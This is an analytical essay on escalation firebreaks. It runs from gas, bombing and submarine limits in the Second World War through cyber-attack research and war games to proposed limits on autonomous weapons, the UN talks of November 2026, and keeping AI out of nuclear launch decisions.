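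The British air force was built around bombing the enemy's homeland. Its chief after the First World War, Hugh Trenchard, said the effect of bombing on morale was twenty times its material effect. The German air force mainly supported the army. Legro thinks this difference is why Germany ignored the British raids of May 1940 while Britain retaliated at once for the mistaken German raid on London. Neither army liked gas. German generals planned fast advances that gas would slow, and many British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it.

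Legro tested his cultural theory of escalation against three others on seven cases. One attributes escalation to the confusion of war, another to the fear of being attacked first, and the third to a general tendency of armed forces to use whatever they have prepared. By his scoring, his own theory predicted all seven outcomes and the third alternative predicted three. The other two each made predictions in six cases and were right in two. This is impressive, but he selected the cases and did the scoring himself. He also left ordinary deterrence out of the comparison, because he was studying escalation that governments did not want.

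Deterrence explains much of why neither side used gas. Both had large stocks and vulnerable cities. Germany had nerve agents, which the Allies lacked, but Hitler's experts told him that the Allies probably had them too. But both sides also feared retaliation by bombing, and they bombed each other anyway. A 2024 EuropeNow review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of the Allies and gas, *Holding Their Breath*, calls this a paradox.

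Part of the answer is what each side stood to gain. In the summer of 1940, bombing was almost the only way for Britain to attack Germany at home, and submarines were Germany's best weapon against British trade. Gas offered neither side as much. When Churchill wanted to consider using it in 1944, his chiefs of staff did not want it to replace explosives and incendiaries, which they trusted more. But Britain had planned to spray gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches in 1940, so dislike of gas might not have stopped Britain from using it against an invasion.

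Culture explains deliberate decisions by top leaders least well. The German air force's preference for supporting the army did not stop it from bombing London for months once Hitler ordered it to. The US Navy had neglected submarine attacks on trade before the war, yet it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Culture explains more when leaders must interpret an ambiguous incident.

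Schelling's idea of a focal point helps to explain why gas incidents were easier to contain than bombing. "No gas" is as simple a rule as "no nuclear weapons", and both sides could still return to it after the incident at Jasło. By the autumn of 1940 there was no equally obvious rule for bombing. But the clarity of the rule can't explain why Germany ignored one set of raids and Britain avenged another. Explaining that requires either Legro's theory or the fact, which Legro acknowledges, that Hitler still hoped for peace with Britain.

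### How the three limits did on the five tests

| Test | Submarines | Bombing of cities | Gas between Britain and Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete? | No: it depended on the ship and on how the captain treated its crew | No: military targets stood in towns | Yes |
| Could the other side see a crossing? | It saw sinkings but not the reasons for them | It saw damage but not where crews had aimed | Mostly, and leaders treated doubtful reports with care |
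| Did both sides believe in it? | Hitler did for a time; his submariners did not | Only weakly, since British air officers pressed for an offensive | Yes, though both prepared for it to fail |
| Was it costly to cross? | Yes, but Germany gained more | Yes, but leaders thought the gains were worth it | Yes, and the likely gains were smaller |
| Did someone guard it? | One captain, far from his superiors | The Cabinet, until it loosened the rule | Senior commanders, who suppressed provocations |

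Neither the submarine limit nor the bombing limit was discrete, and this made their other problems worse, because it is hard to believe in a line or guard it when nobody can say exactly where it is. Guarding the line also mattered for gas, perhaps even in the last weeks of the war. Legro cites a historian's suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks then and that his officers did not carry them out.

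### Iraq and Syria

The norm against gas has also survived serious breaches. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian troops from 1983 and nerve agents from 1984, although it had accepted the Geneva Protocol decades earlier. UN investigators confirmed the attacks, and the Security Council eventually condemned Iraq by name but imposed no sanctions. Iraq kept using gas, and in March 1988 its aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with it, killing as many as 5,000 people.

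The ban on gas had failed as a firebreak. Iran had little ability to retaliate, and the governments that could have punished Iraq mostly did not want it to lose. Three years later, the same Iraqi government did not use its chemical weapons against the American-led coalition that drove it out of Kuwait. The most likely reason is that it feared a much stronger enemy, though its commanders also had little time to organise a chemical attack during the ground war.

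Other armies did not treat Iraq's use of gas as permission to use it themselves. In 1993 governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. Nearly every country has since joined, and by 2023 the members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Schelling feared early on that a first use of nuclear weapons might destroy the inhibition against using them, but with gas a stronger ban followed a long series of attacks. It probably helped that well-equipped armies had found gas less useful than other weapons, so they lost little by giving it up.

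Syria broke the norm against chemical weapons after President Obama had called them a red line in 2012. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and possibly more than 1,400. Obama prepared an air strike but instead accepted a deal in which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but did not give up everything. After another sarin attack in April 2017, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. It struck again a year later, with Britain and France, after a chlorine attack on Douma.

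The Syrian government gained a military benefit from gas but always denied using it, so it never had to argue that gas was acceptable. It also relied heavily on chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that is legal to own. This made violations harder to prove and made the ban less clear, when its main strength had been its simplicity. The penalties came late and did not end the attacks, but no other government began to defend gas as a normal weapon.

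### Lines drawn by means and lines drawn by effects

Cyber attacks are the closest precedent for software that causes harm, whether a government chose the target or, as in the recent break-ins by AI agents, nobody did. Like gas and bombing before them, they raise the question of whether a limit should depend on the method or the amount of harm.

A means-based line depends on the weapon used. *Thresholds in Cyberspace* (Schneider 2019), a set of slides by a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, classifies the nuclear threshold and the chemical weapons taboo as lines of this type. An effects-based line depends on the result, such as an attack on civilians or the spread of war to another country. If a missile and a piece of malicious software each destroy a power station and kill ten people, the two attacks count the same under an effects-based line but differently under a means-based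 one.

Limits based on the type of weapon can be morally odd. Legro notes that Allied troops burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some people thought it illegitimate to kill them there with gas. The ban on bombing civilians made better moral sense, but it was much harder to apply than the ban on gas, because everybody knew what counted as gas.

Farrell and Glaser (2018) write that American military doctrine has mostly judged cyber attacks by their effects. They report that other analysts worry an armed response to a cyber attack could be a dangerous escalation even if it did equal damage. If people see cyber attacks and bombing as fundamentally different, the first side to answer a cyber attack with bombs will seem to have started a new kind of conflict.

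Schneider describes a related problem for the United States, which wants to carry out frequent low-level cyber operations without provoking violent retaliation, but also wants to deter a cyber attack on its vital systems. A rule that cyber operations never justify force would protect its own operations but weaken the threat that deters a large attack. A rule based on damage would strengthen that threat, but other governments could apply it to American operations. Schneider suggests reserving the higher threshold for attacks with violent effects on American citizens or infrastructure, and for attacks on nuclear forces regardless of their effects.

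### What the public makes of a cyber attack

In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans see a firebreak between cyber and physical attacks. They asked people how the United States should respond to hypothetical attacks of both kinds that had the same effects. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, people were less willing to support retaliation for the cyber attacks, which suggests that they did not judge attacks by damage alone.

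The reason is unclear. *Responding to Uncertainty* cites other research in which people reacted psychologically to cyber terrorism much as they did to conventional terrorism, so a lack of fear does not fully explain it.

In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) varied several features of a hypothetical cyber attack at once. Americans generally wanted to retaliate in kind, but they became willing to go further as the economic damage and the number of deaths rose. The two experiments suggest that people treat a cyber attack as less serious than a bombing with the same results, but not that they would rule out force no matter how many people the attack killed, so this limit is weaker than a firebreak.

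Cyber weapons may also give a government an alternative to military force. For the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano surveyed a thousand adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised one of two fictional nuclear-armed countries in a territorial dispute. The crisis began with a cyber incident for only some respondents, and only some could choose a cyber response. Jensen and Valeriano concluded that cyber operations offered an "offramp", because people who could respond with them tended not to choose military force.

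Real governments have behaved similarly. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone, and President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute but allowed a cyber attack on Iranian computers. Iran did not respond with force. Trump evidently thought the two kinds of attack carried different risks, and in this case he was right.

### A war game with 580 players

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studied the most dangerous sort of cyber attack, one against the systems that control nuclear weapons. It used a team exercise, which gave players more time than a survey of the public does, and colleagues to persuade. The exercise involved 580 players in 115 teams over two years, in places that included American military colleges, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71% of the players were American. Most were senior professionals, although only 15% called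 themselves cyber experts and 16% nuclear experts.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and took over a border region. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

The researchers gave some teams an "exploit", a secret way into the enemy's nuclear command system that would probably stop the enemy from launching. Some teams learned that the enemy had the same ability against them. One of the four experimental groups had both conditions, and another had neither. Many analysts had predicted that teams with a vulnerable system would be the most likely to use nuclear weapons, for fear of losing them.

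The results of the game contradicted this prediction. Nobody used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21% of teams with only the exploit used them, as did 11% of teams with both the exploit and the vulnerability. No team without the exploit used them. The average group had fewer than thirty teams, so these percentages represent only a handful of decisions, but the pattern is clear. Players with a vulnerable system often said it made them more cautious because they doubted that their own weapons would work.

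Teams were much less cautious about the exploit. In the second scenario, 82% of teams with only the exploit used it, as did 92% of teams that were also vulnerable. A little over 30% of teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Many players called the exploit less escalatory because it was covert and did not involve explosives. Yet 39 of the 43 teams that planned to disable the enemy's nuclear forces included a cyber attack on nuclear command, often together with air strikes or raids.

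In this case, a limit defined by the type of weapon rather than its effect could get people killed. The players respected the limit on nuclear weapons, and one team called firing first "a Rubicon we did not want to cross". But they thought an attack on the enemy's nuclear command stayed within that limit because the weapon was software. A government whose nuclear forces stopped responding would probably care much more about the effect than the weapon. It might assume that missiles were coming next, and many of the teams did plan to fire them.

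In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a 2026 Texas National Security Review interview, Schneider said that uncertainty about cyber threats had slowed players down in her games, while having cyber weapons made them more confident. Her results differ on how readily people use such weapons. In war games from 2011 to 2016 that she studied, American officials used offensive cyber weapons only after conventional strikes and worried that these weapons might cause nuclear escalation. Teams in the later game were told that the exploit would very probably work, which is more assurance than a real commander could expect. They also had no live opponent, so they didn't have to deal with a response.

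### Is there a line, or are the weapons weak?

As of March 2022, no government had answered another government's cyber attack with physical force, according to *Preventing Cyber Escalation in Ukraine and After* (Healey, 2022). This may reflect a limit, or it might only show that cyber attacks rarely do enough damage to justify a war. Researchers who doubt that cyber attacks escalate often make the second argument. Their case rests partly on features of cyber weapons that limit their impact, according to a summary in War on the Rocks.

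Secrecy may also explain why governments have held back. Lonergan argues in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* that a covert and deniable attack gives leaders time to calm down. A government that has not told its public about an attack is under less pressure to avenge it. If secrecy is the reason for the restraint, it might end with the first attack too public to ignore.

A cyber attack that did as much obvious harm as a bombing would be the best test of these explanations. No cyber attack has come close to killing as many people as a major bombing, but the NotPetya attack of 2017 did comparable financial damage. Russian military hackers aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. The United States and its allies publicly blamed Russia, imposed sanctions and later brought criminal charges. It's hard to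 imagine the same response if Russian saboteurs had blown up $10 billion worth of Western property. This is some evidence that the means of attack matters, although the response may also have been milder because it took months to blame Russia publicly and much of the damage was probably unintended.

Healey thinks the peaceful record may mostly reflect when cyber conflict developed, after the Cold War, when the major powers usually wanted to avoid fighting each other. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that cyber attacks relieve pressure in calm periods by giving leaders a nonlethal option, but can make an acute crisis worse. If Russia expected war on Saturday, Healey writes, it might want to launch its cyber attacks on Friday, and the United States might then want to start on Thursday. Leaders who thought of cyber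 attacks as harmless would take the first step more lightly, which would make this race to strike first more likely.

He put the chance that cyber conflict would escalate into a war between Russia and NATO at less than 10%. No such war followed, as he expected, so the outcome does little to confirm or refute his warning. An hour before it invaded Ukraine, Russia disabled satellite modems across Europe, including some that controlled German wind turbines. NATO governments did not respond with force, but they were also trying hard to stay out of the war for other reasons, above all Russia's nuclear weapons.

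Of the five tests, a line between software and explosives does best on discreteness and worst on visibility. Victims may take months to discover an attack, and Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that a government could mistake spying for an attack, because both begin with a break-in. It is also doubtful that states would believe in the line while the United States, in its doctrine, reserves the right to respond according to damage. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) adds that nobody has experience of using cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, where a mistake about the line would do the most harm.

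## Human control of weapons as a limit

The most discussed limit on military AI is a rule that no weapon may attack without a human decision. Many people find the rule morally compelling, and campaigners count 130 countries that want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. But it would work as a firebreak only if each side could also recognise when the other had broken it. The limits on submarines and cyber attacks were weak because victims saw the damage without knowing what had led to it, and a rule about human control has the same problem.

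### One drone at five settings

A soldier using a small drone with a camera and an explosive charge to attack a supply truck behind the front could control it in several ways. Under remote control, the soldier watches the video and steers the drone into the truck. With lock-on, the soldier picks the truck and the drone flies the last few hundred metres by itself, so it can still hit if jamming cuts the radio link. With operator approval, software searches the video for trucks and flags one, and the drone attacks only if the soldier approves. With an operator veto, the drone shows the soldier its target and attacks ten seconds later unless the soldier stops it. With self-chosen targets, the soldier marks an area on a map and sets the drone to search there for military trucks and attack one, and nobody picks the particular truck.

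Military writers call a soldier who must approve each attack "in the loop" and one who can only veto attacks "on the loop". A drone with a soldier on the loop is still an autonomous weapon, because it will attack if the soldier does nothing. The Pentagon classifies it the same way in its directive on autonomy in weapons.

The army that loses the truck sees the same explosion whether or not a soldier approved the attack. Wreckage might show that the drone carried a chip able to recognise trucks, but not whether it struck without approval. Software controls whether approval is required, and an operator could change that setting in mid-flight. A hit in an area full of radio jamming also proves little, because both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which keeps a pilot in control without a radio link. The best evidence would be in the attacker's own records, which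 it has no reason to hand over in a war.

The rule is not discrete either, because "a human decision" can mean different things. One officer might study a target for an hour, while another approves whatever the software proposes with a click every few seconds, and both would count, at least formally, as having decided. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but leaves open what is appropriate. Tan (2026) complained in July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

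Some weapons that armed forces have used for decades would also break a strict version of the rule. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, note that torpedoes homed in on the sound of ships during the Second World War. Dozens of countries protect their warships with guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because no sailor could approve each shot in time. A treaty could exempt such weapons, but it would then need the kind of detailed terms that Schelling thought enemies could not work out in wartime.

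### Has anyone already crossed the line?

The most famous case comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that, the year before, forces allied with the government in Tripoli had hunted retreating enemy troops with drones and autonomous weapons, among them the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Newspapers took this as the first time a robot had killed people on its own. But the panel did not say that any Kargu-2 had attacked in that mode or killed anyone, and it did not explain how it knew which mode the soldiers had used. The manufacturer, STM, says that an operator has to press the button. The panel's report is credible evidence that the weapon was in Libya, but weak evidence that it was used autonomously.

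The evidence from Ukraine is somewhat stronger. In 2023 New Scientist reported that a Ukrainian company, Saker, said its Scout drone had carried out a small number of attacks without an operator. Saker has a commercial reason to advertise this, although it also risks bad publicity. Most of the AI in Ukrainian and Russian drones seems only to keep the drone on a target that a pilot has chosen. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones that strike independently have appeared in a few places, but that no army has introduced them widely. They want a ban, so they have no obvious reason to play down how common the weapons are.

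There is very little evidence about Sudan. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), lists Sudan among the places where armed forces have used "semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons". It doesn't identify a weapon, an attack or a source for this, and "semi-autonomous" suggests that a person still chose the targets.

The best-documented cases in the Middle East involve decision-support systems. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The story relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers with direct knowledge of the program. The Israeli military replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists and that the tool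 only helped analysts cross-check information.

In September 2026 The Washington Post reported that the US military had used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. That averages about one target every 86 seconds. If ten teams had shared the work, each would have had about 14 minutes per target, which could be enough for a real check, depending on what else the teams had to do.

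Armies have certainly used AI to choose targets for people to approve, and have probably used weapons that chose their own targets, at least occasionally. Nobody can say when the first attack by such a weapon took place. If one happened in Libya, the troops under attack did not treat it as a new kind of war, and their foreign backers did not retaliate for it. With autonomous weapons, the use itself is in doubt, whereas hardly anyone disputes that sarin was used at Ghouta, even though governments argue about who used it.

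### How autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis

A limit that is hard to see might still be worth having if crossing it is dangerous enough. One danger is speed. A commander who expects the enemy's weapons to react within seconds may let his own do the same, because waiting for a person to decide could mean losing his weapons. Each side may then give up human control mainly because it expects the other to.

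Two automatic systems reacting to each other pose a related danger. Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, helped popularise the term "flash war" for it. He compared it with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down about 9%, and most of the way back up, in little more than half an hour. The fall stopped soon after a circuit breaker at the Chicago exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, but no outside authority could pause two armies in the same way.

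In a harmless example of such a loop from 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price a textbook on flies. One program set its price slightly below the rival's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the rival's. Each rule made some sense by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27% per round until it passed $23 million.

Suppose two armies' systems each answered every attack with one 20% stronger. After ten rounds, with one reply from each side per round, the attacks would be about 38 times as strong as the first. If each reply were 10% weaker instead, the attacks would shrink to about an eighth of their original strength. British leaders in 1940 also favoured replies somewhat larger than the attack, but a round took days and the Cabinet could have stopped replying. If the systems took ten seconds a round, all ten rounds would take less than two minutes.

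No flash war has happened, and the analogy with markets is loose. Missiles take time to arrive, and an army runs out of them, while a trading program can place another order almost for free. Leaders also have strong reasons not to let software decide how large a war should be. An escalation loop is most plausible in small, fast encounters, such as two groups of armed drones meeting over a disputed sea. People could still contain such a clash afterwards if they believed neither government had ordered it.

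Automated weapons have already killed people by mistake. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter as threats and shot them down, killing three people. Britain accepted that the loss of the Tornado was an accident because the battery belonged to an ally. A country whose aircraft was shot down by a rival would have less reason to accept that explanation.

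Human control does not always prevent such mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Software would not have been hot, exhausted or afraid, as the crew of the submarine B-59 were, but if its instructions had been wrong for the situation, Arkhipov could not have talked it out of firing.

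Autonomous weapons may also make leaders more willing to take risks. A government that would not send a pilot over a rival's coast may send a drone, because no pilot could be killed or captured and put on trial. How dangerous this is depends on what happens if the rival shoots the drone down.

### What people did in war games

RAND's study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Wong and colleagues (2020), used a wargame to look for these dangers. The game was set in a future East Asian crisis between China and the United States and its allies, all of which had advanced autonomous forces. Players could decide how much human control to keep over their systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The study also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

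Players also switched their systems to more automatic settings to signal resolve. This would be dangerous in a real crisis. An opponent can't see the setting, so the threat works only if someone announces it and the opponent believes it. Once both sides have made this threat, their weapons are on the settings that leave people the least time to intervene.

RAND called the study exploratory, and we can't estimate from a single game how often autonomous weapons would cause escalation. The players had to guess how future machines would behave, and the designers had to decide what the machines did. The game is useful mainly for showing a plausible way things could go wrong.

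The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran a more controlled test, published as *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He gave groups of national security professionals the same crisis, in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft, except that the aircraft had a crew for some groups and was a drone for others. The groups that lost a drone responded with more restraint, and a separate survey experiment supported the result. Because nobody had died, these players felt less anger and less pressure to retaliate.

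Real leaders have reacted similarly. When President Trump called off the 2019 air strikes on Iran, he said that killing an estimated 150 people over the loss of a drone would not be proportionate, and that a pilot on board would have made a big difference. In March 2023 a Russian fighter damaged an American drone over the Black Sea so badly that its operators had to crash it. The United States protested, published video of the encounter and continued its drone flights.

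This is the best evidence against the idea that drones make crises more dangerous, and it suggests that uncrewed aircraft could serve as a buffer between nuclear-armed rivals. But Lin-Greenberg studied remotely controlled drones, and his players were responding to the loss of a machine. A government whose citizens had died in an autonomous attack would not have that reason to stay calm. His players also had time to think, which they might not have if their own weapons fired back automatically.

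Governments may also lose drones more often than crewed aircraft, because they fly drones in more dangerous places and opponents feel freer to shoot at them. If such incidents became four times as common and each was half as likely to lead to war, the total danger would double. Lin-Greenberg's result and RAND's are compatible, because the absence of a crew may help people hold back, while automatic replies take away their chance to.

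### Narrower lines

Outsiders can't see whether a soldier approved an attack, so a limit might work better if it depended on something more visible, such as the target, the number of weapons or the place.

The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Armed forces would give up less than under a general ban, because they could keep the guns that defend ships against missiles. The rule would also be easier to explain, because a weapon that detects human bodies is different from one that detects radar signals. But vehicles have people in them, so states could dispute whether "in practice" covers a drone that hunts trucks. In Ukraine, a large share of drone attacks are on individual soldiers, so the ban would restrict the technology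 where armed forces most want it. Victims would still be unable to tell whether a person or a machine had chosen them.

Another proposal concerns swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their movements and attacks. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn argued in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) that governments should classify armed, fully autonomous swarms with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A large swarm could kill a great many people, and he doubted that its software could reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Calling swarms weapons of mass destruction could help a taboo form, since people already recoil from that category.

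A thousand drones are easy to see, but it is harder to tell whether they are a swarm. Russia sent more than 800 drones and decoys at Ukraine in a single night in September 2025. Most of these flew to coordinates that people had programmed, and on radar they would have looked much like a swarm. A limit on numbers alone would therefore cover weapons already in everyday use. It would also raise the question Schelling asked about small nuclear weapons, which is why anyone should stop at ten rather than eleven.

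Maas and colleagues doubt that drone swarms could soon cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions. They argue that production limits and costs still make swarms a poor substitute for existing weapons of mass destruction. If one drone in ten killed someone, an attacker would need ten million to kill a million people. This argument has since weakened, because Ukraine alone says it can make about four million drones a year. But most of those are short-range and need a pilot, and an attacker would have to get millions of them close to cities without being stopped. Nuclear weapons can do comparable damage with far fewer launches, and Maas and colleagues think the use of AI around nuclear forces is the greater danger.

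A third possibility is to keep autonomous weapons away from nuclear forces, such as missile bases, submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and early-warning radars. Any attack on these forces is visible, and the fear of nuclear retaliation would give both sides a strong reason to respect the limit. The rule would fit well with limits on AI in nuclear launch decisions.

The boundary is blurred where forces have both nuclear and conventional roles, as with Russia's bombers. According to Ukrainian accounts, the drones that hit them in June 2025 were mostly under remote control, with AI to help if the connection failed. Knowing that pilots were steering would have given Russia no reason to feel better about the raid. That suggests a simpler rule against attacking nuclear forces by any means, because an enemy could check compliance without knowing anything about software. But a country like Ukraine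 would have to give up more under this rule, since those bombers attack its cities.

| Test | A human decision for every attack | No autonomous attacks on people | No large armed swarms | No autonomous weapons near nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete? | No | Partly | No | Partly, because some forces have two roles |
| Can the other side see a crossing? | No | It sees deaths, but not who chose the targets | It sees numbers, but not coordination | It sees the attack, but not the setting |
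| Do both sides believe in it? | Leading military powers resist binding rules | The same powers resist | Little sign of it | Little sign of it |
| Is it costly to cross? | Not so far | Outrage is possible, but proof is difficult | Unknown | Potentially very costly |
| Does someone guard it? | The operator, given enough time | Whoever sets the target types | The commander who launches | Senior commanders |

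None of the four passes all five tests. The line around nuclear forces comes closest, largely for reasons unrelated to AI. Human control can still be useful as a safety practice inside an army because it gives a person a chance to stop a mistake. A government can adopt it alone and benefit even if its enemy never learns of it.

### The UN talks of November 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026. The obvious occasion was the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

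An expert group had prepared a text in September. According to The Washington Post, American and Russian officials spent about 15 hours on the last day cutting it down. The other delegations gave up a requirement that weapons work predictably and reliably, and a reference to ethics. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the two countries also forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. That requirement was the closest the text came to the rule that no weapon may attack without a human decision.

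In November the chair proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol, and a clear majority supported the plan. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still committed governments to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to those words too. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold's employer, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the news agencies describe the outcome in the same way.

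The delegates adopted the compromise early on Saturday 21 November. A group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, again by consensus. Jurist reports that governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

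In a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards quotes, the United States argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. It preferred voluntary rules because governments could adopt them faster and update them as the technology changes, and because a treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. This is plausible for some weapons, since a drone that recognises a tank may kill fewer bystanders than artillery fire on the same field. Russia also holds that existing law is enough, and has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests.

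The governments that want a treaty reply that the laws of war were written for people who judge each attack, and that those laws don't specify how much of that judgement an army may hand to a machine. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The opponents are few but have strong militaries. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules. France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts.

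Most of the argument about human control of weapons concerns civilians and accountability, and little of it concerns escalation. A treaty could reduce unlawful killing without giving two enemies a limit at which to stop escalating. The countries most likely to fight each other with autonomous weapons have not accepted such a limit. In the autumn the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials are now working to a timetable for it.

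Governments that want binding rules could write a treaty without the objectors, as happened in 1997 with anti-personnel landmines. That treaty made landmines much less respectable, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But since 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it, because they fear a Russian invasion and want mines to slow one down. Armies that feel threatened could find autonomous weapons just as hard to give up.

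### Limits set by AI companies

AI companies can also refuse to let militaries use their products in certain ways, though such refusals have not always lasted. After employees protested its work for the Pentagon, Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025.

The best-known test came in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for national defence, but that today's AI was not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either, and that a supplier could not dictate how it operated.

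The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk, a designation normally meant for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In March a judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. The dispute shows that a company can hold to a limit despite serious consequences, but also that a government can punish the company and look for another supplier.

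OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The published terms said the military would not use OpenAI's AI to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. That protection depends on a policy the Pentagon can rewrite. In June 2026 Trump gave officials 90 days to update the 2023 directive, and by late September they had not published a new version, InternetUA reports. Congress may also set some rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) records a first step, but rules approved by a panel are still far from becoming law.

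Anthropic's exception also left much military use unrestricted. A chatbot that suggests targets to officers is a decision-support system, so the reported use of Claude in the first day's attacks on Iran was within the company's limits as long as people made the decisions. Small drones don't need a chatbot. The software that recognises a truck fits on a cheap chip, and engineers can build it from freely available vision models, which no AI company can now withdraw.

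## Keeping machines out of nuclear launch decisions

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed some version of the rule that a person, not a machine, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They include the United States and Russia, which weakened the text on autonomous weapons in Geneva. No other limit on military AI has as much support from the governments it would bind.

Keeping machines out of nuclear launch decisions protects the existing firebreak between conventional and nuclear war rather than adding a new one. That firebreak holds only if someone is able to stop before crossing it, and a machine with launch authority would replace that person.

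### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that the Chinese government's summary echoed the affirmation. However, the affirmation is not a treaty and doesn't define human control. It appears in a passage about AI but doesn't itself mention AI.

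The US Congress also set out a policy in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, titled *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*. The section states as national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when officers carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons. It sets no penalty or reporting duty. It doesn't cover how the president reaches a decision, and it supports the use of AI in early-warning networks.

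The other statements vary in scope. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects them, including several that governments made for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

| Country | Recent statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026: a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Advice and launch |
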